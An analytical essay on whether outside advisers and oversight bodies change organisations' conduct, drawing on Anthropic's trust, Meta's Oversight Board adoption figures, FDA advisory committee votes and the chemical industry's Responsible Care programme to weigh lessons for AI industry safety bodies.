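A board can have the formal power to make a decision and still be forced to reverse it if the company cannot operate without the people who oppose it. OpenAI's directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but he returned five days later. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes his return to pressure from Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

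Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against investors trying to vote them out, but the company still needs money. In November 2026 it was preparing to sell about $65 billion in shares, and investors expected it to spend hundreds of billions more on chips and data centres, according to DT Next. If the trust's directors delayed an important model, the share price could fall and employees could lose much of their wealth. The company did warn investors that its mission might lead it to delay or abandon profitable opportunities, which makes such a decision easier to defend but doesn't reduce its cost.

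A seat on a company's board helps most with getting information. Directors are normally entitled to see the company's internal records, so they can ask for the safety tests of an unreleased model and question the people who ran them. GNI's outside members could not get this kind of access to information about secret surveillance. But the trustees are not directors, and they depend partly on what Anthropic and the directors tell them.

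Outsiders can also leave, as EFF and Access Now did. A departure takes some credibility from the body they leave, but it also removes a critic's vote and lets the companies continue without that critic. A threat to leave is therefore most useful when the companies need that group's approval.

Companies can also leave, which may be the biggest weakness of votes in a joint body. Suppose outsiders held a majority on an industry safety body's operating board, as one proposal for a new standards authority would allow, and required a test that cost each member $50 million. A company that valued its membership at $20 million would lose less by resigning than by complying. The outsiders would need customers, insurers or governments to make leaving more expensive than the test. Anthropic cannot resign from its trust. It would have to find enough votes to overrule the trust and explain why it had done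 so.

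## How often advice is adopted elsewhere

Few advisers have voting power comparable to that of Anthropic's trustees, so most have to rely on persuasion. A handful of organisations have recorded how often advisers succeed, across hundreds of recommendations. These counts are less skewed than case reports towards disputes that happened to reach the press, but they measure adoption rather than influence.

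A count of adopted recommendations can show influence only alongside a record of what the organisation planned before it heard the advice, or data on a comparable group that received none. Suppose a company makes 60 of the 100 changes that its board recommends. If similar companies without a board make 45 of the same changes over the same period, the advice probably accounts for about 15 of the 60. Without that comparison, all 60 changes could have happened anyway. GIFCT's 31 recommendations came with neither a record of prior plans nor a comparison group, and most larger counts also lack both.

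### Meta's Oversight Board

The Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Meta's platforms, publishes an unusually detailed record. Its decisions on individual posts are binding but cover very few cases. In 2024 the Board received more than 558,000 appeals and issued 65 decisions. It also made 48 policy recommendations, which are not binding, although Meta must answer them publicly within 60 days. Only the recommendations resemble the advice that an AI safety body would receive.

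The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gives the status, as of 18 August 2025, of the 317 recommendations the Board had made since January 2021. The Board's own staff did the counting.

| Status according to the Board | Number | Share of 317 |
|---|---|---|
| Implemented, with published proof | 60 | 19% |
| Partly implemented, with published proof | 47 | 15% |
| In progress | 89 | 28% |
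| Meta says it has done this or already does it, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Declined after Meta studied whether it was feasible | 12 | 4% |
| Declined | 34 | 11% |
| Omitted or reframed in Meta's reply | 26 | 8% |

The rows add up to 315, so two recommendations are missing, perhaps because Meta had not yet answered them.

Meta's record of implementing the Oversight Board's recommendations looks mediocre or excellent depending on which categories are counted. The Board could confirm full implementation of 19% of its recommendations, and full or partial implementation of 34%. Its headline figure was 74%, which also includes work in progress and Meta's unproven claims, though those four categories add up to 243 recommendations, or 77%. Later in 2025, the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* stated more loosely that Meta "has implemented" 75% of more than 300 recommendations.

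Meta's own figure is higher still. According to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company had committed to implementing, or exploring the feasibility of implementing, 80% of the 326 recommendations it had answered by the end of 2025. That figure includes recommendations Meta agreed only to explore, which commits it to very little.

A fairer measure leaves out the recommendations that are still open. Of the 226 that Meta had finished work on or refused to act on, the Board could verify full or partial implementation of 107, or 47%. *Burden of Proof* (Shiffman, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports an equivalent figure of 41% for December 2023. But the number of recommendations that Meta omitted or reframed rose from 16 to 26 between the Board's last two annual reports.

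#### How the Board checks

In its first year, the Board recorded only whether Meta said it agreed with a recommendation. Meta's replies sometimes addressed a different subject. In 2021, the Board asked for a report on how Meta had enforced all its rules during the pandemic, and Meta replied with a promise about Covid misinformation. The Board then hired staff to follow up. It now tries to ask for one change at a time and to say how it will judge whether Meta has made it. An industry safety body could easily do the same.

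Changes to Meta's public rules are much easier to check than changes to enforcement, because only Meta can see how its software and moderators apply the rules. Shiffman and colleagues found that changes to content rules made up 51% of the recommendations with verified full or partial implementation, while changes to enforcement made up 47% of those still in progress. Enforcement changes also take longer because they involve more teams and systems. Advisers to AI companies would face a similar problem, since they could confirm that a company had rewritten its testing policy but would need internal records to confirm that it was testing differently.

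Meta sometimes closes an Oversight Board recommendation without meeting the test the Board set for it. The Board wanted researchers who had used CrowdTangle, a discontinued tool for studying public posts, to get access to its replacement within three weeks of applying. It asked Meta for a list of the earlier users and evidence that at least 75% of them had got access in that time. Meta launched a new application portal, refused to share the list on privacy grounds, and marked the recommendation complete. The Board had also asked for a survey showing that at least 75% of researchers could continue their work with the new tool. Meta closed that recommendation by citing its improvements and feedback from users.

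Most of Meta's replies to its Oversight Board in 2026 fell between full acceptance and rejection. Meta's *Oversight Board recommendations*, an online table, lists 24 recommendations that the company answered between January and 7 August. It promised to implement four fully and 11 in part, was still assessing three, said it was already doing four others, and rejected two. One of the rejected recommendations was for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content. Meta accepted in part several narrower recommendations on the same subject, such as adding invisible watermarks to images from its own AI tools.

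No independent count covering the whole period seems to exist. The Board wants to look effective and Meta wants to look responsive, so neither is a neutral judge. *Burden of Proof* appeared in an academic journal, but it seems to be the work of the Board's own data staff.

#### From adoption to influence

Even verified adoption can overstate the Board's influence, as its best-known success shows. Meta began labelling AI-generated and altered content in May 2024, after the Board had recommended labels in a case about a doctored video of President Biden. Facebook users viewed more than 360 million labelled items over 29 days that October. But on 6 February 2024, the day after the Board published its decision, Meta announced a plan to label AI-generated images, so it had almost certainly begun work on labels before the decision came out. The Board may still have had some influence, for example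 by persuading Meta to label more kinds of content or to remove less of it.

Measuring the effects of a change doesn't show who caused it. After Meta relaxed its rule on the Arabic word "shaheed", often translated as "martyr", the Board's staff found that the daily number of widely viewed posts containing the word rose by 19.5%. They compared the months before and after without a comparison group, so news events could explain part of the rise. Meta itself had asked for the Board's opinion on the word, which suggests that it was already considering a change.

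The Board also reports that Meta resolved 81% of urgent reports from partner organisations within five days in the second quarter of 2024, up from 69% two years earlier. It presents this as a response to a recommendation in a case from Haiti, but it decided that case in December 2023, so some of the improvement may have come before the advice.

An Iranian case offers better evidence because Meta's earlier position is on record. The company had removed a post containing a protest slogan that literally wishes death on Iran's supreme leader. The Board argued that protesters used it to mean "down with Khamenei", and Meta then allowed such statements during the protests. Meta might have relented anyway under pressure from Iranian users, but the removal shows that it had not already decided to allow the slogan before the Board intervened.

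Shiffman and colleagues acknowledge that the Board would have to control for other causes it cannot see before it could trace a change in Meta's published enforcement figures to one recommendation.

### Meta's policy changes of January 2025

The Frontier Model Forum's founders promised advice on strategy, so it matters whether Meta consults its Board before changing direction. On 7 January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with Community Notes, in which users add context to one another's posts. Meta also dropped some rules against hateful speech, for instance by allowing users to call gay people mentally ill, and stopped scanning for what it considered less serious violations, as The Star's *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul* (2025) describes.

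There is no public sign that Meta asked the Board first. In April the Board complained that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure. The Board made 17 recommendations about them. In one, it asked Meta to identify how the new rules might harm gay and transgender people, reduce those risks, and report on its progress every six months. In another, it asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism" from its policy. Meta replied to both in June 2025 and was still assessing their feasibility in August 2026. Both are in a category that counts toward Meta's 80%.

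Meta consulted the Oversight Board about taking Community Notes abroad only in November 2025, after saying it eventually planned to do so worldwide. The Board set out when Meta should exclude a country or delay the launch there, for example because of armed conflict or an approaching election (Jahangir, 2026, *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*). It also doubted that the notes could serve as Meta's main defence against misinformation, but Meta had already built its American policy around them. In June 2026 Meta said it would partly implement the Board's guidance on weighing these risks.

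Meta's staff have sought the Board's advice earlier on smaller matters. Writing for Meta, Turner (2025) reports in *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* that the teams behind cross-check, a system that gives some users' posts extra review before removal, asked the Board in March 2025 how to extend it to more people, and that the Board guided them towards a sustainable method. Counts of recommendations miss this kind of influence, though the account comes only from Meta. Together with the January changes, it suggests that the Board has more influence over how Meta carries out a policy than over which policy it chooses.

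The Board works under better conditions than most advisers could expect. It has its own staff, and Meta cannot withdraw money it has already committed. In May 2026, Meta extended the funding through 2028 (Reuters, *Meta commits extra funding to oversight board until 2028*, 2026). Yet the Board writes that it "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". When Meta created the Board, supporters hoped that other platforms would accept similar oversight, perhaps from the Board itself, but none has.

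### Committees that advise the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks a committee of outside experts to vote on whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, but it does not have to follow the vote. Both the votes and the agency's decisions are public, so researchers can compare them without relying on either side's account.

In 2019, Zhang, Schwartz and Ross compared the FDA's decisions with the recommendations its advisory committees made at meetings between 2008 and 2015. The agency departed from the committee's recommendation in a little over a fifth of cases. In about three quarters of those, it was more restrictive than its advisers, for instance by refusing a drug they had supported.

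*Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval and colleagues, 2023) covers votes from 2010 to 2021. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved 127 of the 149 new drugs that committees supported (85%) and declined to approve 58 of the 66 that they opposed (88%). Overall, 86% of outcomes matched the votes. If votes and outcomes had been unrelated, with the same overall shares of supportive votes and approvals, about 55% would have matched.

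Whether the FDA appears stricter or more lenient than its committees depends on when the decisions are counted. After one year there were 30 disagreements, and in 22 of them the committee had voted for approval but the FDA had not yet approved the drug. This fits the earlier finding that the agency was stricter than its advisers. But many drugs won approval later, including some that committees had opposed. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Over the whole period, the agency approved drugs more often than its committees recommended. Similarly, a company that delays a product after a warning and releases it two years later would appear in an early count to have followed the warning.

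A delay can still be valuable because the manufacturer may use it to run another trial, so the committee may have changed the outcome even if the FDA eventually approved the drug. When the FDA approved a drug after a negative vote, it usually did not consult a committee again, so nobody knows whether the advisers would have changed their minds. It also sought their advice less often over time. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, a review of the research, interprets this as a sign that the agency uses committees to gain public legitimacy and avoids consulting them again before controversial reversals.

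*Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* looked at 88 meetings on drug approval and safety, at which half the voters were temporary members. The FDA's later action matched the whole committee's recommendation in 85.2% of cases, the temporary members' majority in 87.5%, and the permanent members' majority in 80.7%. The difference between the last two is small enough to be chance. The study therefore gives no sign that the FDA sided less often with people who joined for a particular meeting, which may reassure an AI safety body that wants to bring in specialists for particular questions.

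None of these figures measures influence directly. The committee and the FDA's staff look at the same trial results, so they would often agree even if the staff never heard the vote. The staff also form views before the meeting and choose which drugs the committee reviews. Researchers could get closer to measuring influence if the FDA recorded its intended decision before each vote and later published it.

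A regulator also has different reasons to follow advice than an industry body does. If the FDA refuses a drug, the manufacturer loses the sales. If the FDA approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, it gets much of the blame, and a decision is easier to defend when independent experts supported it. An AI company that accepts a warning bears the cost itself. The FDA's advisers also benefit from the agency's legal power to demand trial data. The 86% agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how often an AI industry safety body will follow its advisers.

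### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The closest parallel to a joint AI safety body with outside advisers is in the chemical industry. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the industry's public standing collapsed. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that all members had to commit to, with codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The association also appointed a Public Advisory Panel of people from outside the industry, who commented on draft codes and told the companies what worried the public.

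Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's effect in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They compared members with non-members from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, using the toxic chemical releases that American plants reported to a federal register. They adjusted for plant size and the chemicals' toxicity. Members did not improve faster, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

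King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties for members that ignored the codes. A company could join and benefit from the programme's good name without changing its plants. The codes could still have helped companies that meant to improve, but members on average showed no benefit. Comparing members with non-members gives some idea of what members would have done without the programme, which the Oversight Board's count cannot do. The comparison isn't an experiment, though, because large and well-known companies were more likely to belong.

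In 2013, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger reported an even less favourable result on pollution. They compared participating plants with statistically similar plants outside Responsible Care, using data up to 2001, and estimated that participation increased toxic pollution. But in a separate study they found that it reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and brings the whole industry bad publicity, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. If AI companies respond in the same way, a joint body may do more to prevent incidents that embarrass its members than to prevent harm to other people.

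In the 2000s the association began requiring members to have their management systems certified by outside auditors, so the early emissions studies do not describe the current programme. Certification gives customers and neighbours more reason to believe that a company has proper procedures, but a company can follow them carefully and still pollute more than its competitors.

These studies test Responsible Care as a whole, not the Public Advisory Panel. The same panel advised the association that all members belonged to, so researchers cannot compare members with and without its advice. The panel may have improved the codes while companies failed to follow them, or it may have had no effect on the codes or on companies' compliance. To find out which happened, a researcher could compare drafts of the codes from before and after the panel's comments, then check whether plants carried out the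 passages that changed.

### Companies' own panels and committees

Many companies consult stakeholder panels about their effects on workers, neighbours or the environment. No large study seems to have compared the measured conduct of companies that have these panels with that of similar companies that don't. Such a study would be difficult because companies call anything from an informal yearly meeting to a standing committee a stakeholder panel, and they seldom publish the advice.

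Studies of internal arrangements are a rough substitute. *Is Environmental Governance Substantive or Symbolic?* (Michelle Rodrigue, Michel Magnan and Charles Cho, 2013) examined whether arrangements such as a board committee on the environment went with better environmental performance at American companies in environmentally sensitive industries. It found little sign of a real effect and concluded that companies mostly used these arrangements to manage what outsiders thought of them.

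This null result is weaker evidence against outside advisers than it may seem. Board committees are made up of company directors, who may share management's priorities more than outsiders do. A company may also set up a committee because its pollution is getting worse, which would hide any improvement the committee made. But directors have more authority than advisers and better access to information. If directors on a dedicated committee make little difference, a company needs to explain why an outside panel with less power would do better.

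The table sets out what each study or count measured and how far its result applies to AI safety bodies.

| Measure | Sample and period | Result | How far it carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's adoption of Oversight Board recommendations | 317 recommendations, 2021 to August 2025 | 34% fully or partly implemented with published proof | Fairly far for one company with a duty to respond, less for a joint body whose members decide separately |
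| FDA departures from committee votes (Zhang and co-authors) | Meetings from 2008 to 2015 | Departures in just over a fifth of cases, mostly towards caution | Not far, because a regulator does not lose sales when it refuses a product |
| FDA decisions on new drugs one year after a vote | 215 votes, 2010 to 2021 | 86% matched the vote | Not far, for the same reason, although the effect of waiting longer is a useful warning |
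| FDA agreement with temporary and permanent advisers | 88 meetings, 2017 to 2021 | 87.5% and 80.7%, no significant difference | Some way, for choosing between standing members and invited specialists |
| Toxic emissions of Responsible Care members and non-members (King and Lenox) | American plants, late 1980s to mid-1990s | Members improved no faster | Far for voluntary codes without penalties, but it does not isolate the advisory panel |
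| Pollution and accidents under Responsible Care (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger) | American plants, pollution data up to 2001 | More pollution, fewer accidents | Some way, if AI companies also guard most against harms to themselves |
| Environmental performance and internal governance (Rodrigue and co-authors) | American companies in environmentally sensitive industries | Little real effect | Not far, because directors are not outside advisers |
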